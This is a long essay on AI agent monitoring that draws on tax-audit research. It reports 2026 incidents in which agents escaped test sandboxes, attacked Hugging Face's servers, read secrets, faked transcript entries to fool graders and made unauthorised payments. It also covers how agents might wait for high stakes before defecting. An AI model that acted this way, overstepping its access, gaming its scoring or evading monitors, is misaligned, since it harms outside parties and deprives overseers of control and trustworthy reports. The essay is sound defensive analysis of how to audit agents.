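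The sample was large enough to give fairly precise estimates even for the top 0.01%, but it covered only about one US return in 10,000 each year, far too few to deter anyone. A developer could similarly use a small random sample to measure how often violations occur where its risk scores are low, and rely on other audits to catch them.

### What taxpayers do when they expect an audit

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best experiment on both tax evasion and deterrence, which covered more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

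Evasion depended mostly on whether anyone else had reported the income. Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the taxpayer's. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3% of income reported by third parties and 37% of income reported only by the taxpayer. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so on these figures the remaining 5% accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low overall rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

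A perfect record of reporting wages is therefore weak evidence of how someone will report income that nobody else can see. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a third-party report would be a record that the agent cannot write or edit, such as a bank's list of payments. Software can compare that record with the agent's account for every run.

After an audit, people reported more of the income that only they could report, and Kleven and colleagues infer that being audited had raised people's estimate of the chance of detection. The letters threatening an audit had a similar effect, which was larger when the stated probability of an audit was higher. This is direct evidence that ordinary people respond to audit rates in the direction the deterrence condition predicts.

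The 37% includes only evasion that auditors found, but a rise in reported income after a letter reveals some earlier evasion even if no auditor could have found it.

In 1995, Minnesota's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers, telling them that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (2001), by Joel Slemrod and colleagues, compared them with a control group that received no letter. Low and middle earners who got the letter increased their tax payments relative to the control group. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, such as the self-employed and farmers, and was not statistically significant among the rest. But the tax reported by high earners who got the letter fell sharply relative to the control group.

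*The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects an auditor to challenge a return, but not to discover everything, might declare less at first to have something to concede. The letter may also have prompted some high earners to get professional advice and find more deductions, which could be legal. The results cannot show whether either explanation is right, because nobody knows what the high earners really owed. The department's own report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), lists Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod on the project's advisory board, so they had some involvement in the experiment they analysed.

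A laboratory study gives another reason audits can backfire. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied how much undeclared income an audit detected. Participants complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones, perhaps because an audit that missed most of their undeclared income showed them they could hide it. A strategic AI agent could similarly learn what it can hide if it found out which of its violations an audit had missed.

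### Evasion that random audits missed

Auditors who examined randomly chosen Americans found that people at most income levels had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, but that the top 0.01% had failed to report only 0.6%. In 2021, in the first version of their study, Guyton and colleagues argued that these audits were underestimating evasion at the top, and their later version gives several kinds of evidence for this. The later version counts honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion, so not all of the unreported income is comparable to a defection.

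The clearest sign came from audits that the IRS had targeted rather than chosen at random. Each year these covered about 17% of the top 0.01%, and auditors recommended an average of $967 million in extra tax. That was 1.2% of the tax the group owed, even if everyone else in it had paid in full. The random audits had put the unpaid share for the whole group below 0.05%. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the random estimate is precise enough to rule out a true unpaid share twice as high as the targeted audits found.

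Offshore accounts explain part of the difference. The US government began a crackdown in 2008, and tens of thousands of people then disclosed foreign accounts. Before joining the disclosure programmes, 98 of them had been randomly audited on whether they had declared such accounts, and auditors had flagged fewer than five. That suggests a detection probability of about 4% at most, though people already caught by an audit would have had less reason to join the programmes later. In the wider data, nearly 7% of the top 0.01% eventually appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than random audits had suggested.

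Private businesses account for more of the evasion that audits missed. In the US, owners of partnerships and of companies called S corporations owe income tax on the profits of those businesses. Auditors who examined an owner usually did not open the business's own return, where much of the evasion took place. They found only about 5% of this income unreported, compared with 37% for people who ran a business in their own name. Separate random audits of 4,515 S corporation returns for 2003 and 2004 found that about 20% of net business income had gone unreported.

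Guyton and colleagues then estimated the effect of including both kinds of evasion.

| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1%'s true income that went unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

The range is wide because the data leave a lot unknown. For example, the estimates assume that Americans hold between $750 billion and $1.5 trillion in tax havens. Even the low estimate more than doubles the unreported share for the top 1%. The same corrections raise the national total by only 11% to 29% compared with the IRS's standard method. An agency could therefore have had a tolerable estimate of total evasion while badly underestimating evasion by the top 1%.

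The IRS adjusts its estimates of tax evasion for what its auditors miss. It compares auditors, assumes that the best ones find everything, and estimates what they would have found in the other cases. This raises the estimate of unreported income from about 4% to about 11% of all income. But almost no auditor found offshore accounts, so comparing auditors could not reveal how much they had all missed. A developer that compared several AI monitors on the same runs would have the same problem with violations that all of them miss.

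Guyton and colleagues also explain why high earners would choose evasion that auditors cannot find. Hiding a large income behind a chain of companies costs little more than hiding a small one. Suppose the scheme costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of an audit finding the income from 100% to 10%. At an audit rate of 17%, the scheme lowers the overall chance of being caught by about 15 percentage points. That is worth $153,000 to someone who would lose $1 million if caught, but only $1,530 to someone who would lose $10,000. At an audit rate of 1%, the scheme would be worth only $9,000 even to the first person, who would not use it because it costs more than that. More frequent audits can therefore encourage concealment if auditors cannot detect it.

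### Three ways to miss a violation

The chance of catching a violation is the product of coverage, audit rate and detection probability, so a low value for any one of them can make that chance low. The next table gives an example of a low value for each. It assumes that a violation is equally likely anywhere, but a strategic violator would look for the places where it is least likely to be caught.

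| Problem | Coverage | Audit rate | Detection probability | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling too little | 100% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Looking in the wrong place | 5% | 100% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Unable to see the violation | 100% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Auditing more cases helps mainly when inspectors have been sampling too few. In that situation, doubling the audit rate raises the chance of catching the violation to 9%. Inspectors who look in the wrong place already audit everything they cover, so they cannot raise their audit rate. Where audits rarely reveal the violation, auditing every case would raise the chance of catching it to only 5%.

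US tax audits had three problems. By 2019 the IRS was auditing only about 0.05% of partnership and S corporation returns. Auditors who examined an owner often looked at the wrong return, and those who looked for offshore accounts rarely had the information to find them. Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's main plants because they were looking in the wrong place.

Inspectors cannot easily use their own results to tell these problems apart, because in each case they mostly find nothing. In Iraq, the answer came from a war and the searches that followed. In the US, it came partly from foreign banks that handed over records of their clients' accounts. Since 2014, third parties have regularly reported foreign accounts to the IRS, so it can now check some offshore income much as Denmark checks wages.

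## Monitoring records and incidents at AI developers

Few AI developers have published figures on what their monitoring finds. OpenAI released some in March 2026 for the coding agents its own staff use, and Tarre reported them. OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. A monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed each run, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and assigned suspicious runs a category and severity level. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, went unmonitored.

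About 1,000 runs raised alarms of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real run reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues hidden aims. The alarms showed that agents were sometimes too willing to work around restrictions to finish a user's task. In one case, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. After it rewrote them, similar cases became less common but did not stop.

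A thousand alarms in five months is about seven a day. If OpenAI monitored 30 million runs, at most about one harmless run in 30,000 raised a moderate alarm. The rate in the earlier example was one in a thousand. Reviewers could probably have handled the extra alarms from a lower threshold. Whether a lower threshold would have caught anything more depends on the miss rate, which OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence on real traffic.

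### The rule of three

A record with no violations still limits how common they can be. If each run has the same independent probability *p* of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*np*</sup>

This falls to 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. An observer who sees no violations in *n* runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gave the earlier limit of 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. For 30 million clean runs, the limit is one in ten million.

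The rule assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*). A monitor that caught 1% of the most serious violations could produce the same clean record even if their rate were as high as one in 100,000, or 300 violations in 30 million runs. For runs that no monitor reads, *s* is zero and the rule gives no limit. There could be as many as 30,000 of these runs, or 0.1% of traffic.

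OpenAI had some evidence that *s* was high. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, and it performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code. If employees had reported 30 cases, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate for such cases below 10%. But employees report only what they notice, and violations that are hard for them to notice may also be hard for the monitor to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that the sabotage test was easier than real use in several ways.

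The rule also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. The March record covers internal coding with the models of that time, so new models, different kinds of tasks and higher-stakes runs each need a separate count. If only 3,000 of the 30 million runs gave an agent the chance to do serious damage, the limit for those runs would be one in a thousand, no matter how many routine runs were clean.

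Copies of one model often respond alike, so thirty million runs may also amount to far fewer independent trials. In July, hundreds of agents broke rules together in a kind of run that the March record did not cover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model for internal use only. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

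Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents working on these tasks looked for other ways to succeed. They found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages and reach the internet through it. About 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among the 198.

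*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

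The next table shows what people at OpenAI could have known at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alarms did not know about the board or see its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
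| 4–5 July | The package store crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs that day and linked them to Hugging Face the next |

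Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face, an outside party, had information that OpenAI lacked, as can happen when inspectors look for offshore bank accounts.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents' actions. The alarm came at 12.03 UTC and staff began stopping the runs at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a machine in OpenAI's research systems.

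### Why the safeguards failed

The main failure was that OpenAI did not run its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, on these evaluations. It had concentrated them on internal coding. In August it described its earlier coverage of coding as "a significant majority", which is vaguer than the March figure of over 99.9%. The wording may just be looser, or coverage may have fallen as use grew.

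In effect, OpenAI closely monitored routine coding but did not read the reasoning of persistent agents that had some of their safeguards turned off and were trying to hack software. An escape from those tests could do far more harm than most coding errors. The clean record from coding provided as little evidence about these agents as the IAEA's inspections of declared fuel had provided about Iraq's undeclared plants.

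On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm and responders correctly identified the source, so missing coverage doesn't explain the failure to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alarm among several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. One likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the staff had an innocent explanation, as Israeli officers did when Egypt massed troops for an exercise. A reviewer who asked only whether the activity came from a test would have cleared it, but might have stopped the run after asking what the agents could reach from there.

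On 5 July, responders dealt with the damage quickly but seem to have treated it mainly as a software security problem. They closed the route the agents had used and resumed testing two days later, with agents that still tended to look for a way out. By 8 July, agents had found another route to the internet.

There is little sign that an alarm threshold was set too high. Security tools raised alarms in June and early July, but none from 8 to 19 July. That gap could reflect either a high threshold or poor coverage. OpenAI's remedies suggest poor coverage, since they include extra sensors on individual machines and a common monitoring standard across its research systems.

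Concealment played a smaller part, although agents did attempt it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the program they thought would score their work. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two organisations may be referring to different logs. This is worth settling because monitors depend on accurate logs.

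Either way, tampering cannot explain why OpenAI took so long to notice, since no monitor was reading these agents' reasoning and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by people. METR cautions that its three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

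OpenAI says that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during its investigation, so a test on the same incident probably overstates their performance. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

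### Incidents found months later

After the July attack, OpenAI set up a public page listing cases in which its agents had misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by 16 October, dating from January to 6 October. Most took place in May or June, and the company took months to find or report them.

The four newest entries all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two of the four "critical". In one, a research model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, a model that was looking up public data gained access to an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In one of the other two cases, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI discovered this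 in September.

The wallet case looks like the result of gaps in monitoring coverage or slow review. The model had written down its doubts about whether it had permission, so a monitor that read its reasoning at the time would have had a good chance of catching it.

The hospital case is different because an automated grader did assess the work. It marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data, so it had a low probability of detecting this kind of violation. A lower threshold would not have helped much if the grader was scoring mainly whether the answers were right.

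The October case comes closest to deliberate concealment. A model OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Developers who add a second AI check to reduce false alarms therefore need some way to verify its results.

Late discoveries also distort estimates of the base rate. An estimate of June's violations based on the cases known at the end of July would have left out at least three, including at least one of the two critical ones. The most recent months will usually look the safest because investigators have had the least time to find what went wrong in them. An operator who raises the threshold after a quiet month may be responding to that delay rather than to a real drop in violations.

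### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risks from agents that AI developers use in-house. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions, and METR keeps the list up to date in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR grades each incident by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it, which is more useful for planning monitoring than a plain count.

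In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if developers had applied it.

That is reassuring only about the agents whose misconduct came to light, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list. If the 44 incidents were a fair sample, finding no agent that defeated its monitor would suggest, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 7% of incidents involve one. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

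The list also can't show which developer's agents misbehave most. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from a larger number, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of those cases and OpenAI three, which probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its agents behave.

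### Waiting for high stakes or overreaching on a task

The agents in the July incident began leaving messages for one another in May, when one needed a missing file for a training task. By early July, they were using the package store so heavily that it crashed and alerted the security team. A patient agent would have avoided this, because it would keep a clean record and its operator's trust until a run offered enough to justify defecting.

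The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many agents had already worked out the correct hidden string without using the intended flaw. They had read that the test would reject an answer obtained this way, so they spent days attacking another company to find a way to deceive the scoring program. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the answer, so it would have accepted the string they already had.

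OpenAI and METR both describe agents that were trying too hard to succeed at a task. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks most were more interested in how the scoring program worked. METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scoring program and 30% in solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

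A more important difference is how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. METR's investigation did not cover whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's own analysis gives some reason to doubt that the underlying behaviour was so rare. It found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to explore, and some earned rewards for doing so. The list of 19 incidents also suggests that the conduct behind the July attack was not exceptional, although the attack's scale was.

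The two accounts also give different impressions of how much the agents restrained themselves. OpenAI quotes several that refused to take part or objected to particular tactics. METR also found such objections, but concluded that they only rarely limited what the agents did. Among agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. METR found that an agent considered alerting a person in between three and six of about 1,300 transcripts and tried to in none of them, so developers should not expect one agent to report another.

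METR found that some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Their aims therefore seemed to extend beyond their own runs, and copies of a model would need such aims to be patient together. The agents also sometimes waited when another agent asked them to. They were not patient, and their behavior was far from a plan to behave well for months, but it weakens the argument that copies could never coordinate on such a plan.

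The two explanations lead to different predictions. If agents overreach, violations should be more common when a task is very hard or impossible, and less common when the agent can give up without penalty. Stakes should matter little. If agents wait, violations should depend on the stakes and on how likely the agent thinks detection is, even on easy tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a harder task or reasoned more, which fits overreach.

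An experiment could more clearly separate overreaching models from patient agents by giving the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks, each with low and high apparent stakes, and varying whether it has reason to believe anyone is watching. A model that breaks rules only on unsolvable tasks is overreaching. One that breaks them on solvable tasks, but only when the stakes are high and nobody seems to be watching, is behaving like a patient agent. The model must not recognise the experiment as a test, or it may behave well throughout.

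In a simpler version, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when given the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that clearer limits prevent much of the overreach. The comparison does not test whether an agent is waiting for higher stakes, because such an agent would also follow the instructions while it had little to gain from breaking them.

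METR could not run such experiments on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The agreed scope also excluded the two questions that would help most here, which are how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that shortly before METR agreed to this investigation, it had urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

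Better evidence about these agents would still not show whether others are waiting to defect. Overreaching agents will dominate any list of incidents because they break rules often and in plain view, while a patient agent won't appear on the list until it defects.

### Changes to monitoring and halting

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. In August 2026, it began to require monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI monitors all use of its stronger Astra models, not only the highest-risk runs. By October, according to Forlini, the company had extended monitoring to all its evaluations and all training of this kind.

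Monitors are also starting to assess whole runs as well as single actions. OpenAI says checking actions one at a time is no longer enough when a run lasts hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the run as a whole does not. It tested a newer system by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the system caught considerably more than before, and everything it missed was of low severity. That is a good result for known kinds of misbehaviour, but replaying past cases can't measure how often the system would miss new kinds.

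OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The biggest change to the response is that, for the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Pausing by default is sensible when a pause causes little disruption and a missed problem could do great harm.

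Much depends on which alarms OpenAI classes as severe. The scanning in June might not have counted as severe, and responders who had already traced it to a test might have felt sure it was harmless. An hour is also a long time for agents this fast. On 11 July, they posted Hugging Face's credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of the company's servers. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if staff did not respond in time.

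In August, OpenAI was also developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. These could save hours in an incident like that of 19 July, but only after someone decided to use them. There is some evidence that the company has become more willing to stop work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its security. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

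## Setting audit rates and thresholds by stakes

OpenAI now monitors all use of its strongest models, but a developer with full coverage still has to decide how many runs get a closer look, and how suspicious a run must seem before anyone acts. It can work out both from the stakes, without estimating how often its agents have misbehaved so far:

1. Sort runs into tiers by the worst an agent could do with the access it has.
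2. For each tier, estimate the ratio of *g*, what a violation would gain the agent, to *ℓ*, what the agent would lose if an audit caught it.
3. Compute the chance of catching a violation that deterrence requires, *g*/(*g* + *ℓ*).
4. Divide by *d*, the chance that an audit catches a violation, to get the audit rate. If the answer is above 100%, strengthen the audits or reduce what the agent can do.
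5. Decide how many of the audits should follow alarms and how many should be random.

Developers should sort by harm because they can usually find out what an agent has access to but can only guess what it would gain from a violation. Without evidence to the contrary, it is prudent to assume that the gain rises with the harm.

### An example with three tiers

Suppose a developer's agents complete ten million runs. In 9.9 million routine runs, an agent would gain a hundredth as much from a violation as it would lose if caught. In 99,000 sensitive runs, such as those with access to customer data, the gain would equal the loss. In 1,000 critical runs, where an agent could move large sums or change security settings, the gain would be nineteen times the loss. Auditing a run has an 80% chance of catching a violation in it.

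| Tier | Runs | Gain ÷ loss | Required chance of catching a violation | Audit rate | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900,000 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 1.2% | 122,500 |
| Sensitive | 99,000 | 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 61,900 |
| Critical | 1,000 | 19 | 95% | 100%, twice | 2,000 |

Even auditing every run would catch only 80% of violations, which is too few for the critical tier. If two auditors check each run and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4% of violations, so together they catch 96%.

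The total is about 186,000 audits, or $9.3 million at $50 each. The critical tier accounts for only about 1% of that. If the developer spread the same number of audits evenly over all ten million runs, it would audit 1.9% of runs and catch a critical violation about 1.5% of the time. That would still deter routine violations, but not more serious ones.

A developer that can't run 186,000 audits shouldn't cut every tier by the same proportion, because a rate slightly below the requirement may deter nobody. In an example from Das and colleagues with two kinds of claim, the authority's payoff is 1.875 if it audits just over a quarter of the higher claims, because everyone then tells the truth. If it audits just under a quarter, everyone makes the higher claim and the payoff drops to about 0.25. Das and colleagues also show that an authority whose budget is too small to prevent this does best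 to spend all of it on the highest claims. With 100,000 audits, the developer could keep the full rates in the top two tiers and have about 36,000 left for routine runs, which is too few to deter routine violations but enough to measure how common they are.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

The 96% figure depends on the two auditors making independent mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of violations and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss the same violation is

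*m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among AI judges that picked the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right over 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. The next table applies these figures to the two audits.

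| Pair of auditors | Correlation | Chance that at least one catches a violation | Largest gain the pair can deter (loss = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 96% | 24 |
| One leading and one open-weight model | 0.07 | 94.9% | 18.5 |
| Average pair among the ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 92.6% | 12.6 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 87% | 6.7 |
| Identical | 1 | 80% | 4 |

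Only the independent pair can deter a gain of 19. The figures are illustrative, since picking the better of two answers is a different task from auditing an agent. But other research also finds that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges provided only about two independent votes.

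Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one reduces the overlap, but the weaker model may miss more. If it caught 65% of violations, the pair would catch about 92%. A person, or a record the agent can't edit, would probably be a better second check than another model, though these studies did not measure that.

More audits help less when the auditors share a blind spot. If 5% of violations would go unrecognised by every available auditor, any number of audits could catch at most 95%. Software engineers faced a similar problem when they had several teams write the same critical program and let the versions vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that this improves reliability only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification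 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments could not establish such independence at the very high reliability this software needs.

A second auditor may also make the first less careful. After experts called for more guards at US nuclear facilities, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that more security forces could produce less security. In the critical tier, if each auditor relied a little on the other and caught 77% of violations instead of 80%, the pair would fall just short of the required 95%.

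### Leaving a margin for error

The ratio of gain to loss is the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose the developer has underestimated every gain tenfold, or overestimated every loss tenfold, which has the same effect.

| Tier | True gain ÷ loss | Planned chance of catching a violation | Chance needed | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 1,125,000 |
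| Sensitive | 10 | 50% | 91% | 187,500 |
| Critical | 190 | 96% | 99.5% | 4,000 |

The planned rates would then deter violations in none of the tiers, and restoring deterrence would take about seven times as many audits. The plan is this fragile because it uses the lowest rates that work. The audits would still catch violations, so an agent that broke rules at every opportunity would soon reveal the mistake in the routine tier. A patient agent would not reveal it, but the audits would still have a 96% chance of detecting its critical violation.

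A margin for error requires fewer extra audits where there are fewer runs. Auditing each critical run four times independently instead of twice would cover the tenfold error in that tier and add only about 1% to the total number of audits. The same margin in the routine tier would add a million audits. Developers can reasonably accept more risk of error in that tier, where they would also discover errors sooner.

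### Combining alarms with random audits

So far the developer has chosen runs to audit at random within each tier. Using a monitor to help choose them can avoid most of those audits. Suppose that in the sensitive tier the monitor flags half of all violations and 1% of harmless runs. If the developer audited every flagged run and a random quarter of the rest, an auditor would still examine 62.5% of violations, but with about 25,500 audits instead of 61,900.

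Every tier needs a floor, meaning a minimum rate of random audits that the developer does not lower because of a good record or low monitor scores. The cost-weighted threshold can show which alarms are worth pursuing, but random audits protect against errors in the monitor itself. If the monitor's scores follow the two-curve model, lowering the threshold until it flags about 2.2% of harmless runs would flag 62.5% of violations, and alarms alone would meet the requirement with about 2,200 audits. But if an agent's violations are of a kind that the monitor never flags, this policy catches none of them, whereas the policy with random audits still catches 20%.

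Random audits are also needed to measure the violation rate. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on the conflict between catching tax evasion and measuring it. They simulated several ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 whose audit results were already known. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16%. Choosing a tenth of the audited returns at random instead reduced the error to 6% and recovered $41.3 million, a difference in revenue that could be due to chance.

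Another method in the study gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection but kept every return's chance known and above zero. It then weighted each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection. This method recovered about as much money and nearly eliminated the systematic error, but a single estimate could be much further off because it depended on fewer cases.

An AI developer that audits its tiers at different rates needs to make the same correction before comparing their violation counts. Suppose random audits at the rates in the first table find three violations in routine runs and three in sensitive runs. The chance of catching a violation was 0.99% in routine runs and 50% in sensitive runs, so the best estimates are about 303 violations in routine runs and six in sensitive runs.

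### Who draws the lots

Foster's tests gave one reason not to let a language model choose the runs itself. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. They made 1,024 separate requests and calculated that an attacker who had watched the patrol would succeed 97% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the patrol were truly random. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked one server in 70% of requests and another in 30%, and almost never inspected the other two.

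Supplying random numbers from outside the model helped, as it did in Foster's tests. Changing the setting that controls the variety of a model's output did not fix the problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models on fifteen probability distributions and also found that the models were poor at producing random numbers.

If a model built from the same base as the agent chooses which runs to audit, the agent might predict its choices by considering what it would choose itself. Selecting runs with ordinary software and a good source of random numbers avoids this. The developer should also keep the selections where agents cannot read them, or select runs after they finish if the audit can wait that long.

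### What to publish

Deterrence depends on what the agent believes about audits, so a secret audit policy deters only as far as the agent guesses it. Avenhaus and Okada note that inspectors under several international safeguards systems announce their procedures in advance. Language models learn from published text, so a published policy may also reach the agents it is meant to deter. Publication also makes it harder for the developer to quietly cut audits after a long run of clean results.

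Publishing an adequate audit rate gives an agent little it can exploit. If it learns that auditors check 62.5% of sensitive runs, it learns mainly that it should expect to lose by committing a violation. If the developer underestimated the agent's gain and set the rate too low, publishing the rate can do harm, because the agent would learn that it can expect to gain from a violation. Secrecy might then work better if the agent overestimated the rate, but that would be luck, and an agent that discovered the real rate might behave worse.

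A sensible compromise would be for the developer to publish the audit rates and the rules for sorting runs, but keep secret which runs are drawn for audit and which kinds of violation its monitors tend to miss. An outside body could perhaps confirm that the draws took place. Publishing the sorting rules carries some risk, since an agent could use them to look for runs that count as routine but where it would gain more by defecting.

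### Patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a published, randomised policy of this kind. They could not guard every road and terminal at once. Before 2007 they staffed one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so an attacker who watched long enough could predict where it would be.

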